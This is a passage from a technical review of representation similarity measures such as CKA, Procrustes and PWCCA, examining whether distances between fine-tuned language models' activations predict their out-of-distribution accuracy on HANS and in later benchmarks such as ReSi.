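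Models seem to differ in several unrelated ways that affect OOD accuracy. Among the hundred BERT-large models of D'Amour and colleagues, the rank correlations between accuracies on HANS, Antonymy and the Numerical test were all about 0.1 or less. Pretraining with different seeds probably adds more such differences, along with many that don't affect accuracy on any test.

If this explanation is right, measuring only the information needed for the task should predict accuracy better than measuring the whole representation. The probe's correlation of 0.32, compared with at most 0.16 for the geometric summaries, fits this prediction. But Yang and Park did not test CKA, Procrustes or any other distance from a good model as a predictor, so their experiments don't show directly how well those measures would have ranked the 278 models.

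## What do the measures overlook or distort?

CKA hardly responds to changes in small principal components, while PWCCA is so sensitive to the random seed that it can miss larger differences. Ding and colleagues demonstrated both faults on BERT-base models before fine-tuning.

### Deleting principal components

One test of sensitivity deleted principal components from the activations of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. It measured how far each reduced representation was from the full one, and how well a probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen activations, could still tell positive from negative movie-review sentences (the SST-2 dataset). A distance counted as detectable once it exceeded the average distance between two BERTs pretrained with different seeds.

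| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

The probe's accuracy was 80% with all components, and chance is 50%. By the time CKA shows a larger difference than a change of seed would produce, the probe's accuracy has fallen more than halfway to chance.

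The formulas explain why. Let *v* be the share of the variance that survives the deletion, and let *q* be the share of the sum of squared variances that survives. After normalisation, the distances between the full and the reduced representation are

squared Procrustes distance = 2(1 − √v)

CKA distance = 1 − √q

In the earlier example, one component of the representation has half of the variance and 500 others have 0.1% each. Deleting those 500 leaves *v* at 0.5, so the squared Procrustes distance is 0.59 out of a possible 2. But *q* is still 0.998, so the CKA distance is only 0.001.

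Ding and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity is why CKA follows OOD accuracy less closely than the other measures do. It can't be the whole explanation, since CKA does as well as the others on HANS at layers 6 and 7. The deletion test is also artificial, because fine-tuning changes components without removing hundreds of them.

### When sensitivity to the seed is a fault

The specificity test compared every layer of one pretrained BERT-base with every layer of the same model and of another with a different seed, averaging the results over five pairs of models. One would expect layer 7 to resemble the other model's layer 7 more than distant layers of its own model. According to PWCCA, it is closer to every layer of its own model. CKA does much better, placing the other model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes is in between, placing the other model's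 layer 7 closer only when the layer in the same model is four or five steps away.

Ding and colleagues suggest that the seed adds noise mainly to unimportant components, and that the layers of a single network tend to preserve these components. Each BERT layer adds its output to its input, so weak components can pass through several layers almost unchanged. CCA weights these components as heavily as the important ones, and PWCCA's weighting evidently doesn't correct for this enough.

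They then turned both tests into rank correlations, using the same protocol as for HANS but with probe accuracy in place of OOD accuracy. The pretraining seed varied in both sets of models, along with the layer in one set and the number of deleted components in the other. The table gives Spearman's rho. In QNLI, the second probing task, the goal is to predict whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

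| Measure | Layer and seed, QNLI probe | Layer and seed, SST-2 probe | Deletion and seed, SST-2 probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.862 | 0.890 | 0.860 |
| CKA | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.751 |
| PWCCA | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.870 |
| Mean CCA | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.753 |

Procrustes never ranks first here but is always close to the best. PWCCA clearly beats mean CCA only in the deletion test. All these correlations are much higher than those on HANS, probably because going from layer 2 to layer 12, or deleting 700 components, changes a representation far more than changing the fine-tuning seed does.

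The specificity test treats every difference between seeds as noise, but the hundred HANS models differ only in their seeds. A measure unaffected by seed would give all of them a distance of 0 and couldn't rank them. Adding the same amount to every distance leaves the order unchanged, so a large distance between seeds doesn't by itself make the ranking worse. The ranking can predict accuracy if the part of the distance that varies from model to model is related to accuracy. On HANS, some of that variation is related to accuracy, and Ding and colleagues concluded that their intuitive test had been too strict.

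Also, the specificity test varies the pretraining seed, while the HANS experiment varies the fine-tuning seed. PWCCA's sensitivity may be useful for fine-tuning seeds but a fault for pretraining seeds. This fits its results on the challenge set, where it came last of the three main measures on both Antonymy and the Numerical test.

### Similar inputs give similar activations

CKA can be high between two networks simply because they process the same inputs. If two photographs have nearly the same pixels, almost any network's early layers will give them similar activations, which raises the CKA between networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compares an image network trained normally with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. In the early layers, CKA was fairly high in both comparisons, although the networks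 had completely different filters.

Cui and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the similarity of the inputs. Let K be CKA's table of dot products for one network, and let K₀ be the same table computed from the raw inputs. They replace K with

K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K₀, K⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the results, so α is the coefficient from an ordinary regression of K on K₀. The corrected table can have negative eigenvalues, which CKA doesn't allow, so the method sets those to zero and rescales the rest. Correcting both networks' tables this way and then computing CKA as usual gives deconfounded CKA, or dCKA.

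A small demonstration with 20 images compared the first layers of two networks with essentially random weights. CKA gave them a similarity of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 it gave a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy. dCKA more sensibly scored the random pair lower, at 0.43, compared with 0.72 for the trained pair.

The correction hardly improves the prediction of OOD accuracy. On the ResNet-18 networks, it raised average rho from 0.139 to 0.145 and average tau from 0.098 to 0.102, which means that the share of pairs in the right order rose from 54.9% to 55.1%. The relative gain was largest for images with altered contrast (15%) and smallest for zoom blur (1%).

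dCKA should improve only slightly on CKA when every model processes the same inputs, because the inputs' own structure then raises all the similarities by roughly the same amount and has little effect on their order. Cui and colleagues expect the two measures to lead to similar conclusions for networks that share a dataset and differ only in initialisation. The hundred BERT models are close to this case, so dCKA would probably not change their ranking much.

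Applying dCKA to BERT also requires deciding what to treat as the raw input. The CLS token enters the first layer as the same vector for every sentence pair, so using it would leave dCKA with no differences in input similarity to subtract. One would have to use something else, such as the average of all the token embeddings.

The correction helps much more when the comparisons use different datasets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian versions of a sentence-similarity task. They then measured how similar each fine-tuned model was to the pretrained one on text in the fine-tuned model's language. They expected this similarity to be lower for languages less like English, and they measured a language's likeness to English by how poorly a classifier could tell the two apart. The rank correlation between model similarity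 and likeness to English was −0.231 for CKA and 0.717 for dCKA, the corrected measure. This result covers only four languages, and it doesn't show that dCKA can predict any model's accuracy, because the test compared model similarity with language similarity.

### Outliers and harmless shifts

CKA can also change drastically when a model's behaviour doesn't. Davari and colleagues proved this for a simple change, in which some inputs' activations all move by the same distance in the same direction. Let ρ be the share of inputs that stay in place. As the distance grows, the linear CKA similarity between the original and the altered representation approaches

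ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √γ

Here *m* is the average activation vector of the inputs that stay in place, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original activation vectors. The participation ratio γ is the effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if all the variance is in one component, and 20 if twenty components share it equally.

The formula also applies to a single outlier, because moving one input is equivalent, after centring, to moving all the others the opposite way. For 9,815 inputs, a γ of 20 and an outlier whose original activations had a typical length, the similarity falls towards 0.0005, even though the other 9,814 inputs haven't moved.

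This happens because the shift creates a new principal component, which dominates CKA once it is large enough. Suppose the new component accounts for half of the total variance and is unrelated to the existing ones, which have a γ of 20. The CKA similarity is then only 0.22. Procrustes is also affected, though less, with a squared distance of 0.59. Mean CCA barely changes, because the shift alters the set of patterns that the neurons can produce in at most one dimension, so at least 767 of BERT-base's 768 canonical correlations remain 1.

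A single outlier needs to be extreme to have this effect. It must be about 100 times as far from the centre as a typical input to account for half of the variance among 9,815 inputs. If a third of the inputs move together, a shift of about twice a typical input's distance from the centre is enough. So for a three-way task like MNLI, the more realistic danger is that fine-tuning pushes one class further from the other two in some models than in others.

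Davari and colleagues tested such a shift on the last hidden layer of an image network, using 10,000 training images. They moved some of the images' activations in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA similarity quickly fell to 0, although one linear classifier could still label both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. If fine-tuned BERTs differ in how far apart they place the three MNLI labels, this might also contribute to CKA's poor ranking at layer 12.

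They also trained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when all its layers were made to look alike, and to 85.4% when they were made to look as different as possible. They could also arrange the table of CKA values into a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot with almost no loss of accuracy. In one of the altered networks, training had moved part of a single class away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

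Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to manipulate CKA, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. They advise most caution when the training procedure is unknown or varies, as with models downloaded from public collections. The risk is much lower with a hundred runs of the same script.

CKA can also miss a change that breaks the model. It stays at 1 if we rotate a layer's activations, but the model will usually fail unless we also adjust the weights that follow. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) discusses this problem for two networks stitched together through a small trained layer. In that paper, stitching layers that preserved accuracy well could still lower CKA considerably.

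### Few inputs and many neurons

With too few inputs, unrelated representations look similar. CKA suffers less from this than CCA does, but its usual version is still biased upwards. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximation for random, unrelated data. If both representations have *P* neurons and there are *n* inputs, it simplifies to

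expected CKA similarity ≈ P / (P + n + 1)

This assumes that all directions have equal variance. Otherwise, the participation ratio γ can roughly take the place of *P*.

| Inputs | Chance similarity, 768 equal directions | Chance similarity, γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 9,815 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

The bias comes from the diagonal of the dot-product tables, where each input is compared with itself. These entries are always positive in both models, so they raise the CKA score even when the models have nothing in common. Debiased CKA leaves them out and adjusts the centring to match. The same study compared image networks with recordings of brain activity, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Shuffling hardly lowered the usual CKA but brought debiased CKA down to about zero.

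Cui and colleagues' demonstration is an extreme case because it uses only 20 images, so some of the 0.99 similarity between random networks may come from this bias rather than from similar inputs.

Even debiased CKA has some bias. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. It proposes using the squared difference between the two models' centred similarity tables, which does have one. Estimates of this distance become more precise as the two representations get closer, which would suit comparisons of fine-tuned copies of the same model. However, nobody appears to have tested it as a predictor of OOD accuracy.

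Sampling neurons causes a different bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that it makes debiased CKA too low, especially if γ is high. With 100 neurons sampled from each network and a γ of 20, debiased CKA would be about 16% too low. This matters most for brain recordings. With BERT, we can use all 768 neurons, so the problem arises only if someone samples them to save memory.

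Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any measure:

1. Compute the similarity *s* between the two representations.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one representation and compute the similarity again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the values exceed.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ.

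Researchers often compare all pairs of layers and report the highest similarity, which tends to be higher for deeper networks just because they have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues also use shuffling to correct for this. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, take the highest similarity each time, and compute the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each pair of layers separately doesn't remove the inflation.

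A well-known earlier finding was that language models become more similar to vision models as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 inputs, this calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and lowered the correlation for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours.

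Xiong and colleagues object that a zero point found by resampling doesn't remove the underlying bias. Shuffling shows how high unrelated representations score, but the bias may be different for partly similar representations.

The bias matters less for ranking fine-tuned copies of one model than these results suggest. The copies have the same width and process the same inputs, so the threshold τ should be nearly the same for all of them, and calibration then preserves the order of similarities above τ. The bias becomes a problem when the models have different widths or when only a few hundred inputs are available.

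### Checks before trusting a ranking

A user can look for most of these faults with in-distribution data alone. The easiest check is to shuffle the inputs of one model and confirm that the similarity drops to about zero. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) does this with 25,000 inputs for layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, and its debiased CKA on shuffled pairs is at most 0.00054.

Researchers can also calculate how much of the CKA similarity comes from the largest component. If the share is 99%, the ranking depends almost entirely on that component, and Procrustes or mean CCA may rank the models differently. To find out whether a few inputs are responsible, researchers can drop the 1% with the longest activation vectors and rank the models again.

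Shifts that move all examples of a class together need a different check. Since the in-distribution examples have labels, one can remove these shifts by subtracting from each activation vector the average for its label. If the ranking then changes a lot, the original ranking depended on how far apart the models place the classes, which may have little to do with how they handle word overlap.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and interpreting each result in light of what the measure compares. Mean CCA and CKA make a useful pair because they have nearly opposite faults. If they order the models in the same way, the order is probably not due to faint noise or one dominant component. If they disagree, as at BERT's layer 12, the user can't tell from in-distribution data which one to trust.

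The choice of inputs can also affect the measured similarities. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that how well similarities carry over from one dataset to another depends mainly on the models' training objective, and less on their architecture or size. Ranking the models separately on two halves of the inputs shows how much of the order is sampling noise. Ranking them again on a second dataset for the same task, such as SNLI for models trained on MNLI, is a harder test of whether the order holds.

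Finally, the user should choose the layer before looking at any OOD scores. Someone who tries all 12 layers and reports the best correlation can adapt the shuffling method of Gröger and colleagues. This means shuffling the accuracy scores among the models, finding the best of the 12 correlations, and repeating this many times to see how high it gets by chance. If some models share a pretraining seed, the shuffles have to keep those models together.

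## Do representation distances track model behaviour in later benchmarks?

Predicting OOD accuracy from representation distances relies on the broader assumption that models with similar representations behave alike, which later benchmarks support only weakly. For language models, most correlations between representation distance and ordinary behaviour are positive, but those for the CCA variants, CKA and Procrustes range from about −0.4 to 0.7 depending on the model and task, and no measure is best across all of them.

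### The six tests of ReSi

The broadest comparison is *ReSi*, in which Klabunde and colleagues evaluated 24 similarity measures, including CKA, SVCCA, PWCCA, Procrustes and GULP, on language, image and graph networks. The language models are BERT, ALBERT (a variant of BERT whose layers share weights) and SmolLM2-1.7B, all fine-tuned on MNLI or the movie-review task SST-2. The distances come from the last hidden layer, except in the layer test.

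| Test | How the models differ | What the distances should reflect | Inputs used for the distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Seed | Gaps in ordinary test accuracy | Ordinary |
| Output difference | Seed | Different answers to the same inputs | Ordinary |
| Label randomisation | Share of random labels in training | Which models had the same share | Ordinary |
| Shortcut affinity | How often an added token reveals the label in training | Which models had the same rate | Ordinary text plus a random token |
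| Augmentation | How heavily the training text was altered | Which models had the same amount | Ordinary |
| Layer monotonicity | One model, different layers | How many layers lie in between | Ordinary |

None of these tests compares distances with OOD accuracy. The accuracy and output tests use in-distribution data for both the distances and the behaviour. Only the shortcut test uses inputs that break a pattern in the training data.

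### Accuracy and individual answers

For the accuracy test, Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned ten models per task and correlated the distance between two models with their accuracy gap over all 45 pairs. On HANS, Ding and colleagues measured every distance from the best model. Comparing all pairs is closer to the situation of a user who doesn't know which model is best. The table gives Spearman's rho, which is positive when models further apart tend to have a larger accuracy gap.

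| Measure | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, ALBERT | MNLI, SmolLM2 | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, ALBERT | SST-2, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| SVCCA | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| PWCCA | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.33 | – | – |

CKA has the highest average of the four, at 0.28. A rho of about 0.30 would be statistically significant with 45 independent pairs. These pairs aren't independent because they come from only ten models, so the threshold is higher and many of these values could be due to chance.

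Ordinary accuracy may also be harder to predict than HANS accuracy. Models that differ only in seed vary widely in HANS accuracy but have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so much of the difference in ordinary accuracy between two of them is noise. A weak correlation with ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a stronger one with OOD accuracy.

The output test avoids part of this problem by comparing individual answers. Two models that are both 84% accurate have an accuracy gap of zero, even if they make quite different mistakes. Klabunde and colleagues measured how often two models choose different labels and how much their label probabilities differ, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the latter. Over the same six settings, CKA's average correlation is 0.38 with label disagreement and 0.34 with the difference in probabilities. Distance correlation, which resembles CKA but uses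 Euclidean distances between inputs instead of dot products, averages slightly higher, at 0.41 for both.

These averages also hide the effect of how each input is represented. That choice is separate from the similarity measure, but it can determine whether the measure appears to work. For BERT on MNLI, CKA's correlation with label disagreement is −0.01 using the CLS token and 0.33 using the average over all tokens. For ALBERT, the same switch lowers the correlation from 0.57 to 0.16.

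### Does any measure win consistently?

Across all the language tests, CKA has the best median rank, followed by distance correlation. Procrustes comes seventh, SVCCA eighth, PWCCA seventeenth and GULP nineteenth. CKA ranks lower on other kinds of network, coming eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

CKA isn't best on every language test either. It poorly separates BERT models trained on SST-2 with different proportions of random labels. Aligned cosine similarity, which rotates one representation onto the other and averages the cosine between the two vectors for each input, separates them almost perfectly. PWCCA ranks low overall but orders the layers of BERT and ALBERT perfectly, which agrees with the earlier finding that it is very good at recognising layers of the same network.

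The overall order is nearly the reverse of that on HANS, where PWCCA did best of the three main measures and CKA did worst. One reason is probably the number of inputs. SST-2's validation set has 872 sentences, and a BERT layer has 768 neurons. By the same counting argument, at least 768 + 768 − 871 = 665 of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1 for any two models. SmolLM2 has 2,048 neurons per layer, more than the number of sentences, so CCA can't distinguish any of its models. The benchmark also sets GULP's λ to 0, which makes it equivalent to mean squared CCA and gives it the same problem. Boix-Adserà and colleagues regard the adjustable λ as one of GULP's advantages, so its nineteenth place is weak evidence of how it would perform at other settings.

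But this can't be the whole explanation, because PWCCA's correlations with accuracy are also close to zero on MNLI, which has 9,815 inputs. For BERT, the pretraining seed may matter too. Klabunde and colleagues started from BERT models pretrained with different seeds because Merchant and colleagues (2020) had found that fine-tuning changes BERT relatively little. ALBERT and SmolLM2 each start from a single pretrained model. The BERT results are therefore more comparable to the challenge set, and the ALBERT and SmolLM2 results to the HANS experiment.

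If varying the pretraining seed weakens the link between distance and behaviour, the correlations should be lower for BERT. On SST-2, CKA's correlation with accuracy is much lower for BERT (−0.06) than for the other two models (0.66 and 0.48), but on MNLI it is about 0.2 for all three. The benchmark therefore only partly supports this explanation.

### Shortcuts

The shortcut test is the most similar to HANS because it compares models that rely on a misleading cue with models that don't. Klabunde and colleagues added a token to each training example that could reveal the label. For BERT and ALBERT, it was a new special token at the start of the text, and for SmolLM2, it was an answer token in the prompt. On MNLI, the token matched the label in 35%, 84% or 100% of the training examples. It is nearly useless at 35% because MNLI has three labels. On SST-2, which has two labels, the rates were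 56%, 89% and 100%. They trained five models at each rate.

Every model then received test inputs with random tokens. Models that had learned to rely on the token did badly, much as models that rely on word overlap do badly on HANS. The benchmark tested whether models trained at the same rate had the most similar representations.

A measure scores well if, among all 105 pairs of models, it ranks the 30 pairs with the same rate as the most similar. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if those 30 pairs all come first and about 30/105 = 0.29 if the order is random.

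| Measure | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, ALBERT | MNLI, SmolLM2 | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, ALBERT | SST-2, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| SVCCA | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Procrustes | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| PWCCA | 0.56 | – | 0.75 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

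Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. Its average is slightly higher than CKA's, mainly because it does much better for BERT on SST-2.

A measure that scores 0.6 may still detect very well whether a model relies on the shortcut, and fail only to detect how much. Suppose a measure perfectly separates the models with a useless token from the rest, but doesn't distinguish the 84% models from the 100% models. The 30 same-rate pairs are then mixed at random with the 25 pairs that combine these two rates, and the score is about 30/55 = 0.55. CKA and Procrustes may behave this way for BERT on MNLI. For BERT on SST-2, both score well below 0.55, so they must also fail to separate some models that rely on the token from models that ignore it.

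The shortcut test differs from the HANS experiment mainly in its inputs. In the HANS experiment, the distances come from ordinary MNLI pairs, most of which don't reveal whether a model relies on word overlap. In the shortcut test, they come from inputs on which the shortcut fails, so the models already give different answers. This is like measuring the distances on HANS itself. Good scores on the shortcut test therefore show that the measures can detect differences in behaviour on the inputs used to compute them, but not that they can predict differences that appear only on other inputs.

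A closer test would compute the distances on inputs whose tokens are always correct, then correlate them with accuracy on inputs with random tokens. This would take little work because the trained models are public, but Klabunde and colleagues don't report it. The test would probably still be easier than HANS, because the models differ in their training data as well as their seeds.

### Combining several layers

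All the measures so far compare one layer at a time. *From Layers to Networks* extends CKA to several layers, using a method called alternating diffusion. It starts from CKA's table of dot products between inputs. After centring, let Kᵢ be the table for layer *i*, let *N* be the number of inputs and let J be a table filled with ones. The method computes

Pᵢ = J/N + αᵢKᵢ

with αᵢ small enough that no entry is negative. Each row of Pᵢ adds up to 1, so one can read it as the probabilities of jumping from one input to each of the others, with similar inputs more likely. Multiplying the tables of several layers gives the probabilities for a walk that takes one step in each layer. Two inputs end up strongly connected if a chain of similar inputs links them through the layers. The final measure, AD-CKA, applies the CKA formula to the two models' products.

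The random walk turns out to be a roundabout way of multiplying the centred tables. Their rows and columns add up to zero, so all the mixed terms vanish:

P₂P₁ = J/N + α₁α₂K₂K₁

CKA then removes the constant J/N by centring again. If a component has the same pattern in every layer and is twice as strong as another in each, it is 2⁸ = 256 times as strong in the product of eight layers. AD-CKA therefore depends even more than CKA on the largest components, provided they persist through the network.

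On SST-2, AD-CKA has the highest correlation with accuracy differences for both BERT (0.43) and SmolLM2 (0.58). The highest correlations among the 24 older measures are 0.35 and 0.57. But for ALBERT on SST-2, AD-CKA's correlation is only 0.14, compared with 0.66 for CKA. On MNLI, AD-CKA's correlation is −0.09 for BERT, −0.25 for ALBERT and 0.02 for SmolLM2. Its average over all six settings is 0.14, half of CKA's.

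The choice of layers also makes the best results look better than they are. The accuracy test uses layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 of BERT but layers 17, 21 and 24 of SmolLM2, and the output test uses different layers again. The paper describes these layers as the ones that worked best and doesn't mention using separate data to choose them.

The result on Ding and colleagues' challenge set is more relevant, because it concerns OOD accuracy and uses all eight layers of BERT-medium. AD-CKA's rho is 0.41 on Antonymy and 0.20 on the Numerical test, and its tau is 0.29 and 0.14. (The rho and tau headings in the paper's table seem to be swapped, since its values for the older measures match the original ones only if the headings are switched.) These tau values mean that AD-CKA orders between 64% and 65% of pairs correctly on Antonymy and 57% on the Numerical test, compared with 59% and 54% for the best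 older measure.

A measure that only separated the nine models sharing the reference's pretraining seed from the rest could reach a rho of at most about 0.25 on Antonymy. AD-CKA exceeds this, so it must also order some of the other ninety models correctly. But those ninety come from only nine pretraining runs, so even a rho of 0.41 could be due to chance. The reference is also still the model with the highest OOD accuracy.

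The improvement fits the earlier results on this set, where GULP did best when it gave little weight to weak components. If different pretraining seeds produce irrelevant differences in the weak components, multiplying the layers would suppress those differences. Applying AD-CKA to the hundred HANS models would help test this explanation, since those models share one pretrained BERT and measures that emphasise large components did worse on them.

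### What a small distance guarantees

Some distances come with a mathematical guarantee about behaviour, but only for inputs from the distribution used to compute them. By definition, the squared GULP distance is an upper limit on the average squared difference, over such inputs, between two representations' ridge-regression predictions for any target of limited size. Boix-Adserà and colleagues stress that this covers all such targets at once, whereas a probe tests only the one a researcher picks.

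*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* averages over targets instead of taking the worst case, and shows that several popular measures equal the average similarity, or the average distance, between the linear readouts of two representations. The measures differ in how they penalise large readout weights. The average treats the target's values on different inputs as uncorrelated, so most targets look like random labels. A meaningful target, such as which noun is the subject, has very little influence on the average. The result also covers only a given finite set of inputs.

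Neither result covers HANS. Suppose one model has a neuron for word overlap, another has a neuron for matching subjects, and the two properties coincide on every ordinary input. The activations are identical on those inputs, so CCA, CKA, Procrustes and GULP all give a distance of 0. On "The lawyer visited the doctor", the properties differ and so do the models' answers. No measure could detect this difference between the models from ordinary inputs alone.

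Extending the guarantee to new inputs requires an assumption about them. If no kind of input is more than *W* times as common in the new data as in the old, the average squared difference can grow by a factor of at most *W*. Fewer than 300 of MNLI's roughly 392,000 training pairs directly contradict the overlap shortcut that HANS tests, so *W* is more than 1,300 for a test made up only of such pairs. An average squared difference of 0.001 on MNLI could become 1.3 on that test. If the models' answers are coded as 1 and −1, that is enough for them to disagree on about a third of the pairs. Strictly speaking, *W* is infinite for HANS, because its template sentences don't appear in MNLI.

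Under these guarantees, a small distance implies similar readouts on the original inputs, but a large distance doesn't imply a large difference on any particular task. Ranking models by distance, however, assumes that a model further from the reference is less accurate.

The guarantees also assume that a new readout is fitted to each representation, whereas a fine-tuned model already has its own classifier. Fitting new readouts can hide differences between models. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) simulated human judgments with one of 20 image networks, then fitted all 20 to those judgments. The network that had produced the judgments fitted them best in fewer than 80% of cases.

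### When function and representation come apart

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite a proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) that similarity in function and similarity in representation can be completely independent. The proof concerns deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. The basic reason is familiar from CCA: the next weights can undo any invertible matrix G applied to the hidden layer. For a network with two layers,

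W₂W₁x = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x

The CKA and Procrustes distances between the hidden representations W₁x and GW₁x can be large even though the outputs are the same. CCA is unaffected by G, but it has a similar problem if the hidden layer contains extra directions that W₂ multiplies by zero, because these can differ between two networks without affecting any output. Two networks can also have the same W₁, and therefore identical representations, but give different outputs because W₂ differs.

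If two linear networks agree on enough varied inputs, they agree on all inputs, so their OOD accuracies are equal, but the distance between their hidden layers can still be large. This example doesn't show how common such cases are. Fine-tuned copies of one BERT start from the same weights, so their hidden layers probably don't differ by an arbitrary invertible linear transformation. This may be why distances track their behaviour better than the theory suggests.

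### Similar representations, different answers

Usama and Chang looked for the same separation in trained language models. They tested 14 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For each pair of models, they computed CKA on the activations at the last token of each problem.

If similar representations led to similar answers, CKA should be higher on problems where two models agree. They found the opposite:

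| Problems on which the two models | Average CKA similarity |
|---|---|
| give the same answer | 0.906 |
| give different answers | 0.951 |
| are both right | 0.897 |
| are both wrong | 0.959 |
| are right in one case and wrong in the other | 0.935 |

CKA was also higher on the 201 problems that at most four models solved (0.897) than on the 224 that at least ten solved (0.830). The gap was almost the same when two models of about 70 billion parameters were added. Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems make the models spread their attention over the whole input, so that the activations depend less on each model's strategy. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They attribute this to arithmetic allowing few correct methods, so that models that succeed must work in similar ways.

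Sample size could produce the same pattern. CKA is biased upwards with few inputs, and each row of the table uses a different number of problems for each pair of models. The overall hard and easy groups are similar in size, but the groups within a subject may not be. If few science problems are hard for these models and few mathematics problems are easy, the bias alone would raise CKA for hard science and easy mathematics. Usama and Chang confirmed the overall result by counting shared nearest neighbours, but chance overlap also rises with fewer inputs. Using equal numbers of problems and debiased CKA would show how much of the effect remains.

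Another of their results fits the theory better. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether the model's answer was right, then applied it to other models. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But removing the directions the probe used changed only 5.5% of the answers on problems most models solved. Models can therefore have information in common that has little influence on their answers, and a distance computed over the whole representation still depends on that information.

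Models with random weights also had a higher CKA with one another (0.864) than the trained models did (0.612), so a high CKA between two language models need not reflect anything they have learned.

This study is less relevant than *ReSi* to fine-tuned copies of one model, because it compares models from different families, which differ in architecture and training data as well as in behaviour. It also compares groups of problems rather than models, as a ranking would. Usama and Chang don't report whether model pairs with higher CKA agree more often when all 91 pairs are measured on the same problems, which would test the assumption behind a ranking.

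## Does distance from the pretrained model predict OOD accuracy?

Users can measure distances from the pretrained model without OOD labels, which they would need to identify the best fine-tuned model if that were the reference. But they need a reason to expect models closer to the pretrained model to generalise better or worse, and there are arguments for both. Nobody appears to have ranked fine-tuned language models by their representation distance from the pretrained model and compared the ranking with OOD accuracy, so the evidence is indirect.

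### Why staying close might help

Pretraining gives a model features that work on many kinds of input, and fine-tuning on a narrower dataset may damage them. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain how this could happen. They compare ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained layers and trains only a linear classifier (the head) on top.

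Their theory concerns a network with two linear layers. The first layer turns an input x into features Bx, and the second, the head v, turns these into the output vᵀBx. Gradient descent changes B only in directions that occur in the training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs in those directions but not the features of inputs in entirely new directions, although the same head has to work for both.

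For example, suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. Linear probing keeps the feature and learns a head weight of 2, which is right for all inputs. Fine-tuning changes both the head weight v and the feature's weight b on x₁ until vb = 2. The feature's weight on x₂ stays at 1, so the model outputs 2x₁ + vx₂. With very small training steps, v² − b² stays constant, so the final v depends on the head's starting weight.

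| Starting head weight | Final b | Final v | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 2x₁ + 1.25x₂ |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2x₁ + 1.41x₂ |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ |

All three models fit the training data perfectly, but their error on inputs where x₂ isn't 0 is larger the further b has moved from its pretrained value of 1. Distance from the pretrained model would rank these three perfectly by OOD accuracy. The last row shows why Kumar and colleagues recommend training the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network, a method they call LP-FT.

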